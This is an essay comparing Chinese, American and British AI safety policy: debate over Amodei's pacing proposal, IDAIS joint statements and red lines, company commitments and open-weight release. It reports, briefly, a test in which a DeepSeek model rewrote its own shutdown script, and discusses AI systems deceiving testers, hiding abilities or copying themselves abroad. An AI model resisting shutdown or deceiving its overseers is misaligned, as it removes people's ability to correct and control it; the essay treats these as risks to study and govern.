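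Several facts don't fit a purely commercial explanation. Before Amodei's essay, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking for the ability to pace development. Many of them presumably own shares, but so many signatures are hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic has since started work with embedded evaluators, who could embarrass it. Altman said that slower development had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Only the companies can say exactly how much they slowed down, so these statements need the kind of outside checking that Amodei proposes.

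The contracts for computing power don't show whether a company sincerely wants slower progress either. A company needs computing power to serve its customers as well as to train new models, so it could want slower progress and still buy it.

A warning can also be true even if the people giving it profit from it. If a profit motive were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit the Chinese replies too, since Chinese developers gain if there is no slowdown. The Global Times boasts that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. The commercial objection is a good reason to look closely at who writes the rules and who pays for them, but it provides almost no evidence about whether recursive self-improvement is dangerous.

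### Can Washington restrict chips and ask for help?

Xiang Ligang, another telecoms analyst, called it contradictory for Amodei to want China's cooperation on pacing while also wanting to restrict its chips, computing power and models. The two aims aren't strictly contradictory. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. A government can also use restrictions as a bargaining chip, which is roughly what Salib suggests.

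But a bargaining chip is useful only if a government is willing to trade it, and in his November essay Amodei still wants the United States to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would benefit greatly from a safer world, but it would get no relief from the measures its government resents most. Few Chinese officials would want to defend such a deal at home.

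The disagreement is partly about how soon the decisive period for AI will end. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the paper's assumption that everything important will happen within about two years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, finds that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Such a delay is extremely valuable if the next few years decide everything, but otherwise the United States will have given up some Chinese goodwill for a temporary gain.

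Of the four objections, Xiang's is the best criticism of Amodei's diplomacy. But it doesn't justify China going without its own safety rules, which don't depend on American chip policy.

### Are only some systems dangerous?

Gao's argument is the most important one, because it would still apply if an impartial body proposed the slowdown. Most AI systems will never rewrite their own goals, so it seems wasteful to delay all of them, including useful ones in medicine or weather forecasting, because of the few that might.

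In practice, Gao's view is closer to Amodei's than it appears from the headlines. A system that rewrites its own goals is clearly a candidate for the speed limits Amodei wants on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also proposes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which are all ways to find the dangerous systems. They still disagree about whether to limit the overall pace at the frontier as well.

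Xue's warning on the same panel is the main difficulty for Gao. If a developer can't tell in advance which model will cross its limits, a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous ones. It would have to either wait for an accident or make every developer near the frontier move slowly enough to test properly. The second option is more or less what Amodei calls pacing. Gao could reply that better tests would solve the problem. They might, but someone would have to develop them before the models arrive.

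Gong's comparison with aviation has the same weakness. Regulators certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and if certification takes an extra year, the manufacturer waits. Regulators also ground aircraft before they fully understand what is wrong. In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China was the first country to ground the model, and the American regulator followed two days later. Similarly strict rules for AI would sometimes slow all frontier development, and China would have a precedent for acting first.

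In a more confident version of Gao's view, the state can simply switch off an AI system that misbehaves. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the likely response in Beijing as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. The Chinese state could probably do this faster than most governments, but doing so would help much less if the system had already copied itself to computers abroad or had hidden its abilities until then.

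### Leading on safety without a pause

A person can want China to lead on AI safety and still reject a pause. Gong wants mandatory incident reporting, which few countries have, and opposes letting executives set the pace. Someone who believes that engineers can make AI safe while they develop it will think tests and reports matter most and that a pause wastes time. A pause would also delay a country that is trying to catch up.

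Amodei too wants to lead by example on safety and won't stop while a rival continues. In November he wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Liu Shengyu, an engineer, writes that if he stopped work, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and would rather it were open and cheap for everyone.

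Zeng Yi, who advises developers to slow down, sees safety as a harder problem. He believes nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence safe. If he is right, tests and incident reports won't be enough, and China can't lead on safety without restraining some of its own AI development. Lifland, who works in the United States, is closer to Zeng than to Amodei. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown.

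An American pause without new chip restrictions would address most of the objections the Chinese experts raised in September, though Gao would still object. A slowdown that China proposed on its own terms would also address most of them, but none of the speakers in Hong Kong is reported to have suggested one.

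## Where do Chinese and Western safety researchers agree?

Chinese and Western safety researchers disagree much less about AI's dangers than about who should slow down and who would gain from a slowdown, which were the main issues in the argument over Amodei's essay. Since 2023, well-known scientists from both sides have written five joint statements on extreme risks, and some Chinese scientists have signed Western open letters. These scientists want developers to test models before release and outsiders to check the results. But the first and latest joint statements don't mention chip export controls or which country should act first, the questions that caused most of the disagreement in September.

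### Five joint statements

The statements come from the IDAIS meetings, which Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives the full text in English and Chinese.

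The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and to require independent audits. If an AI system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), then chairman of BAAI.

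The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English version, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced systems won't cross the red lines, while in the Chinese version they must prove this to get regulators' approval. The Chinese wording is closer to a licensing requirement, which is roughly how China already treats public chatbots.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red lines that the Oxford signatories had asked for but not specified. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

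- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction
- enable cyberattacks

Geoffrey Hinton signed with Bengio and Russell. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun, as well as Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies the text as applying mainly to governments, so these executives weren't making commitments for their companies. The organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists BAAI as an event partner. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of official support because the organisers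 neither name nor quote the officials.

In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". The Oxford signatories had already used that phrase, but the Venice proposals for emergencies and enforcement were new. Governments would make agreements and set up institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems wouldn't cross lines such as those drawn in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which carries the statement, also includes a penalty, under which countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This is much tougher than the UN plan Zeng later led, whose reviews could damage only a country's reputation. The Venice signatories included Zeng, Yao, Xue, Fu, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

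The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt mostly with deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had described such risks mostly as future ones. The scientists asked for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, along with Yao, Xue, Fu and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhou Bowen attended, and his laboratory helped host the meeting, but IDAIS lists only two of the laboratory's researchers as signatories.

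The group's latest statement dates from its April 2026 meeting at the Royal Society in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources and no government backing would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

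*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a signed statement that Tsinghua AIR published in full, calls for a "legal compact", not just voluntary commitments, to set the levels of cyber capability at which developers must test a model before release and delay it if necessary. It also asks developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

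The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, and they wanted developers to research ways of removing dangerous biological knowledge from those models' training data. These limits would fall heavily on Chinese companies, so Yao and Zhang's signatures are more convincing than their support for a general warning would be.

The London signatories also said that leading AI jurisdictions, particularly the United States and China, have a special responsibility to coordinate. Fu and Zeng take a similar position in their own writing, and neither position would have China start alone.

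Although this text was carefully negotiated, its English and Chinese versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translation slip and doesn't affect the recommendations.

### How could anyone verify a red line?

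The Beijing red lines concern what an AI system is able to do. In Shanghai, the scientists asked for red lines around actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification so that countries wouldn't declare their own laboratories compliant.

Some red lines are much easier to check than others. To test for self-copying, evaluators can put a model on an isolated computer, give it tools and a reason to copy itself, and count how often it produces a working copy. British testers could then check a Chinese result by using the same set-up. Power-seeking is harder to measure, because an ordinary business AI agent also tries to gain money and influence for its owner. Deception is harder still, since a model that deceives well may look honest in the test.

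Outside testers would also need access to the model, preferably including versions the company uses only internally. An agreement on red lines would then require real concessions from both countries. Cai Cuihong's condition on model weights would rule out the most thorough checks.

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks shows that a clear rule isn't enough, and that governments would also need to agree in advance what happens to a model that crosses a line. The summary of that red line appears to rule out developing systems that can carry out such attacks. In London, the scientists wrote that some frontier systems can already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. They now ask for tests, delays and controls on access, which suggests they are trying to manage a capability they once wanted to prevent.

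### Chinese names on Western letters

Chinese scientists have also signed letters written by Western organisations. Their signatures show that they accept the text, but not that they helped write it.

Huang and Zeng signed the March 2023 pause letter published by the Future of Life Institute, an American group. That May, the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua.

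The list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has grown since then and includes at least four more people from Chinese institutions: Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Qin Hongwei of the company SenseTime, and Brian Tse. Yao isn't among the names shown.

Yao signed a more demanding statement in October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin signed too. The Future of Life Institute also lists a company executive named Peng Zhang but doesn't identify the company. Zhipu's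 chief executive has the same name, but it is a common name, so the signatory may be someone else.

The prohibition could last for decades, so Yao's signature is good evidence of how seriously he takes the danger. It also puts him closer to Zeng than to the Chinese experts who rejected a slowdown in 2026. China Daily, a Party newspaper, mentioned the letter and its support among scientists when it introduced Zeng's interview on superintelligence.

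### A shared summary of the evidence

Researchers who disagree about policy can still agree about the evidence. Bengio chairs a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI that the nations at the Bletchley summit asked for. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts on the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua is among the people it lists. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

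Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Nominating a panel member therefore doesn't mean a government approved the findings. In contrast, governments, including China's, approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line.

Chinese participation in the report is useful even though the report doesn't require China to test a model, report an incident or accept an inspector. A Chinese scientist who knows the report can explain the evidence to officials in Beijing, who may trust that explanation more than a briefing from an American company.

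### What Chinese companies promised

Companies have made promises of their own. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. That December, an industry alliance under CAICT published commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers says the Chinese text "closely" mirrors the Seoul one. That is true of many of the topics, but the most important Seoul promises have no clear counterpart among the Chinese commitments that Concordia AI describes:

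| Chinese commitments, as revised in 2025 | Closest Seoul commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams | Assign responsibility and resources for managing risks | Small |
| 2. Safety testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Seoul links the results to limits on risk |
| 3. Data security | None of its own | Only the Chinese companies treat this as a separate promise |
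| 4. Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Seoul is more specific about theft of weights |
| 5. Model transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how it works in practice | Seoul covers the company's decisions as well as its models |
| 6. Prevention of frontier risks and misuse | Assess severe risks and support research on risks to society | The Chinese text doesn't define frontier risks |
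| 7. International exchange on safety | Work towards sharing information | Small |
| None | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Missing from the Chinese text |
| None | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Missing from the Chinese text |

The last two rows matter most. The Chinese commitments don't clearly prohibit a company from releasing a model after tests show that it gives useful advice on making a pathogen. A company that signed in Seoul promised to decide beforehand which test results would stop it from releasing a model.

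The companies revised the text in July 2025. They kept the first five commitments unchanged, broadened the sixth from research to prevention and added the seventh. But they removed the sixth commitment's references to agents and embodied AI (robots and similar machines). Concordia AI reports that Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE joined the original 17 companies. The five new companies are mostly in phones, telecoms and cybersecurity, so they add little coverage of frontier AI.

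DeepSeek may have dropped out. AI Frontiers says it was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, but Concordia's count includes all the original companies. Both could be right if DeepSeek didn't sign the revised text but its first signature still stands. Its absence would matter because DeepSeek is one of China's most capable developers.

Companies' signatures are weaker evidence of agreement on safety than their number suggests. Neither set of promises is binding. By October 2025, compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the Chinese commitments, but Concordia AI calls the disclosures relatively generic.

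### The same tests

Laboratories' testing practices offer firmer evidence of agreement. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in 2025, it used Inspect, the free evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results showed Chinese work converging with British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and its methods. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception, on AI that does its own research, or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

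Engineers who use the same software can rerun each other's tests and argue about particular results. The convergence has mostly come from Chinese researchers adopting Western tools. Shared tests can also have shared blind spots. The Shanghai framework's two biology tests come from American groups, so evaluators in both countries could miss how much a model helps a real person.

Politics also limits cooperation. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, a partner in the Beijing dialogue, on its Entity List, which forbids organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. Researchers may still talk to BAAI, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage them because it is unclear what they may discuss on a technical subject like AI.

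### What Chinese readers see of Western essays

Western safety writing also reaches people in China who never attend a dialogue. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 pieces in mainland Chinese media about four American essays on superintelligence. "AI 2027", which describes a race between the United States and China, and Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" each probably reached more than a million readers in China. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views.

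About 85% of the pieces took no position on the essay they discussed. The study calls this "serious, sympathetic engagement", which seems too generous, since summarising an argument neutrally isn't agreeing with it. But the coverage shows that many technically educated people in China know the case for worrying about loss of control.

But they often know only part of the argument. All four essays deal with competition between the United States and China, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. The financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment company's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

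The government probably didn't order these cuts, since all four originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese writers did discuss the rivalry. AI Frontiers attributes most of the choices to individual editors, who acted out of caution or because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics.

Whatever the reason, the cuts make Western authors seem easier to agree with. A reader of the edited translation sees that Amodei fears losing control of AI but could easily miss that he also wants to keep China behind. In May 2026 the study found no coherent state message about advanced AI. By September, state media were attacking Amodei's plan. Readers who sympathize with a Western author because of an edited text may stop doing so once they read the rest.

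### Do the same people sign everything?

A sceptic could say that all this agreement comes from a few professors who travel a lot. The signatures on the first four IDAIS statements partly support this:

| Meeting | All signatories | From Chinese institutions | Of these, first-time signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 9 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 4 |
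| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

These figures come from IDAIS's published lists, which don't include Zhang Ya-Qin among the Venice signatories even though he attended. Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least once. Six of them (Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang) provided 19 of the 43 Chinese signatures. Counting signatures instead of people would therefore make the agreement look much wider than it is.

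The Carnegie Endowment points out that Yao, Xue and Fu also help lead CnAISDA. In Venice, the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds for dangerous AI, and five months later CnAISDA called for such thresholds in its founding document. A foreign official who heard the idea from both groups might think two Chinese bodies had reached it independently.

But the group has broadened. More than half of the 25 signed only once, and eight signed for the first time in Shanghai, including a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun and two people from CAICT. Four of the seven Chinese people identified above as signatories of the extinction statement signed none of these four IDAIS statements. Western signatories recur just as much, with Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signing all four. Some repetition is natural in a dialogue because people negotiate more easily with those they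 already know.

The bigger gap is between the signatories and the institutions that would have to act. Nobody on these four lists represents DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, or gives OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Even a signature from inside an institution may not change its priorities. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, but four months later CAICT rated loss of control as a medium-low priority.

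The joint statements are good evidence that senior scientists from China and the West can agree on specific safety measures, including some that companies in their own countries would dislike. They don't show that most researchers in either place would sign them.

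## How do the Chinese proposals differ from US and UK approaches?

Scientists from China, Britain and the United States can sign the same statement on AI, but their governments want different things. The US government mainly wants American AI to stay ahead, and it resists strong regulation. The British government wants a global agreement that keeps people in control of AI, which is close to what Xue Lan and Zeng Yi ask for. Within China, the researchers worry most about catastrophe, while the minister of state security starts with political order.

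### The American position

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The department asked it to work through voluntary agreements with companies and to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

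President Trump has mostly resisted going further. In September 2026 he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, as Lee recounts. On November 19, the day before he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. But the federal government has recently used export controls and other regulations to oversee risks from AI development, as the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh notes in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*.

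Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government opposes the kind of law that most resembles what Chinese safety researchers want.

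### The British position

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It covered both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies, but these commitments required very little of them.

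Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test their models because no British law gives it a right of access. On November 29, 2026, its leaders wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems (letter quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

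The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposed answer, a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
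- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are only headings so far, without thresholds, deadlines or penalties. Britain's Budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But Britain has no AI law of its own, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

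### The UN, the G20 or direct talks?

The Chinese state wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and Zeng's 2025 plan also gave it that role. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration had also promised, in its AI Action Plan two months earlier, to counter Chinese influence in such bodies. It prefers to deal with China directly, as it did when the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026.

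China is less committed to the UN than its speeches suggest. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, and ten days later China signed up the first members of WAICO in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin concludes that China probably intends WAICO as a rival to the UN, but that WAICO's work on training and access to computing power closely matches a fund the UN has proposed. He therefore thinks Western countries should take part as observers instead of boycotting it.

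The Geneva meeting also showed a difficulty with using the UN to address frontier risks. In more than 1,500 submissions, most non-government groups put safety first, but governments put capacity building first. A body that reflects what most governments want may well focus on training courses, as WAICO seems likely to.

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, but on the second day it agreed plans for pre-release model testing with a smaller group that excluded China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

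The G20 is a compromise between these groups. It includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers, but most WAICO members have no seat of their own. Burnham's choice is therefore closer to the small summit group in the memo that Xue and Zeng co-authored than to Zeng's UN plan.

### What does safety include?

On September 13, 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin (陈一新), published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chen runs the agency responsible for foreign espionage and for political security at home. The Chinese text lists six risks in this order:

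1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI hold others back through export controls, control of standards and closed-source products.
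5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions disrupt society and make it hard to say who is responsible.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

Loss of control isn't one of the six risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) translates the first as a threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security". The fourth is mainly a complaint about American policy.

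Lee, who works for an American think tank on technological competition, treats the essay as the best evidence for a broader argument. In the American debate, the tension is between safety and speed, as people disagree about how fast developers should build more capable models when nobody can fully test or secure them. In China, Lee argues, the main tension is between control and speed. The Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy, but it doesn't want to lose control of information, data and social order.

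Lee finds this tension in the bureaucracy. Chen's ministry and the internet regulator (CAC) mostly favour control, while the state planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology mostly favour speed. The division isn't strict. The industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content, for example, and the CAC supervises TC260, whose safety framework covers loss of control. Lee thinks the researchers who worry about frontier risks have much less institutional power than either side.

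The rules for chatbots fit Lee's account. According to China Media Project, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Sample questions published with the standard test whether a model treats promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 helped write the standard, so the same companies use the word *anquan* for both purposes.

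Chen's essay is weaker evidence about the rest of the government, because a security minister would be expected to begin with political security. The day after his essay came out, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework. In the preface, TC260 asks whether AI's speed and direction might go beyond what people can foresee and control. Burnham asked much the same question eleven weeks later. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote about an earlier stage of this work on the CAC's website. According to China Daily's summary, the framework is supposed to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, which together cover both Chen's fears and Zeng's.

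The Party's idea of control also gives it a reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Hengesbaugh points out that Chinese developers could face serious consequences if one of their agents escaped a test environment and stole government data. Chen wants new laws on AI research and clearer legal responsibility for companies, which would increase the pressure on developers.

But an AI system can be under one kind of control without being under the other. A system that writes convincing political rumours at its user's request is under human control, yet it still belongs at the top of Chen's list. A model that gives approved answers about Taiwan while hiding its real abilities from testers is exactly what Andrew Yao fears, but it could pass the content tests, so a government that runs only those tests could miss it.

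The American law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes political rumours, and Zeng or Yao could accept almost all of it.

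The federal government is less consistent about keeping politics out. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it tested their security but also counted how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. It found that they did so four times as often as American models. This gives some support to Cai Cuihong's worry that American tests will treat political differences as safety problems. However, CAISI's finding about narratives was information for buyers, whereas a Chinese chatbot needs the regulator's approval to launch.

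Observers at the 2026 WAIC disagreed about whether Chinese thinking is changing. Graylin's contacts near the regulators still defined safety as security and information control, and he expects proposals about loss of control to get little support. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, thinks Xi's speech at the conference was groundbreaking. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on the subject "could have been written by me". Both can be right, because Xi can change what officials talk about much faster than regulators change what they test.

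### How fast should AI develop?

The US government has the simplest position on pace of the three. The full title of its 2025 plan begins "Winning the Race", and before the September 2026 summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He said China wanted this too.

Chinese officials reject a slowdown, but they focus somewhat more on the speed of adoption. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chen recommends a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, and more research on chips and software, but he doesn't propose slower development either. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported Chen's warnings together with the government's refusal to slow down.

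In principle, a government that mostly wants adoption could accept limits on frontier models more easily than one that wants the best model. Factories and hospitals could meet most of the AI+ targets with existing models. Accepting limits would probably be harder than this suggests, because China also wants to catch up with the United States and its researchers disagree. Zeng wants to slow down, while Gao Wen puts development first.

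Burnham has said frontier AI is advancing much faster than anyone expected, but none of the four guardrails limits the pace. The weekend before his speech, he asked Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis how worried they were about it.

This leaves a gap in the British position. The first guardrail requires people to be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene. In its letter, the AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current techniques can guarantee this for more capable systems. Together, these imply that developers shouldn't build such systems until better techniques exist. Burnham hasn't drawn that conclusion, although Zeng does so from the same premise.

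### Should anyone be able to download the best models?

The case for releasing a model's weights is partly about access. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a Tsinghua discussion of the largest open-weight model so far, examines how far such models are global public goods. A university in a poor country can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if a foreign company or government wants to cut off access.

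The other part is shared scrutiny. Outsiders can examine an open model's weights directly, which they can't do with a model they reach only through its developer's website. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect and modify open models and use them for defence. Kristy Loke gives an example in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American proprietary model refused to help with the company's defence, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was used instead.

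However, a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, presents the popularity of Chinese models as a limit on any safety policy that depends on the developer's own controls. The operator of an online service can filter requests, ban users and fix a newly discovered fault for everyone at once, but a developer can't do this for copies that people run on their own hardware.

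In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. Researchers can find the fault by examining the published model, but people will still have the faulty copies.

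The strength of the two arguments depends on the model. For most models, wide access matters more than the ability to recall them, because the harm they could do is fairly limited. If a model could help a stranger make a pathogen, the harm from one bad user could outweigh the benefit to a great many good ones. Chinese researchers have reached roughly this position. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 report recommends releasing open-weight models in stages, and the London statement that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed calls for tests and, where necessary, delays, but neither would end open release.

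Companies have begun to adopt parts of the researchers' approach. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in September. On December 3 DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy that requires separate approval for open-weight release, even if the company has already cleared the same model for its online service. The policy refers to red lines from the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but DeepSeek still decides for itself whether a model passes.

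DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. This comparison makes sense for judging how much danger a release would add. But if every developer uses it to justify going slightly beyond the last release, the accepted level of danger will keep rising without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable. The comparison with closed models has a different problem, because their developers can still block a dangerous user after release.

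Chen's essay gives no clear official line on open-source AI. He counts closed-source products among the tools countries use to hold others back, but he also warns that the open-source agent OpenClaw leaks users' data and lets outsiders take over devices. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules. Graylin found laboratory leaders in Shanghai who had felt no government pressure to close their models, despite press reports that officials might restrict exports of the most advanced ones. In October the commerce ministry published draft export controls that exempt technology already released as open source, according to AsiaOne. Beijing seems to want more control over its best models without giving up open release.

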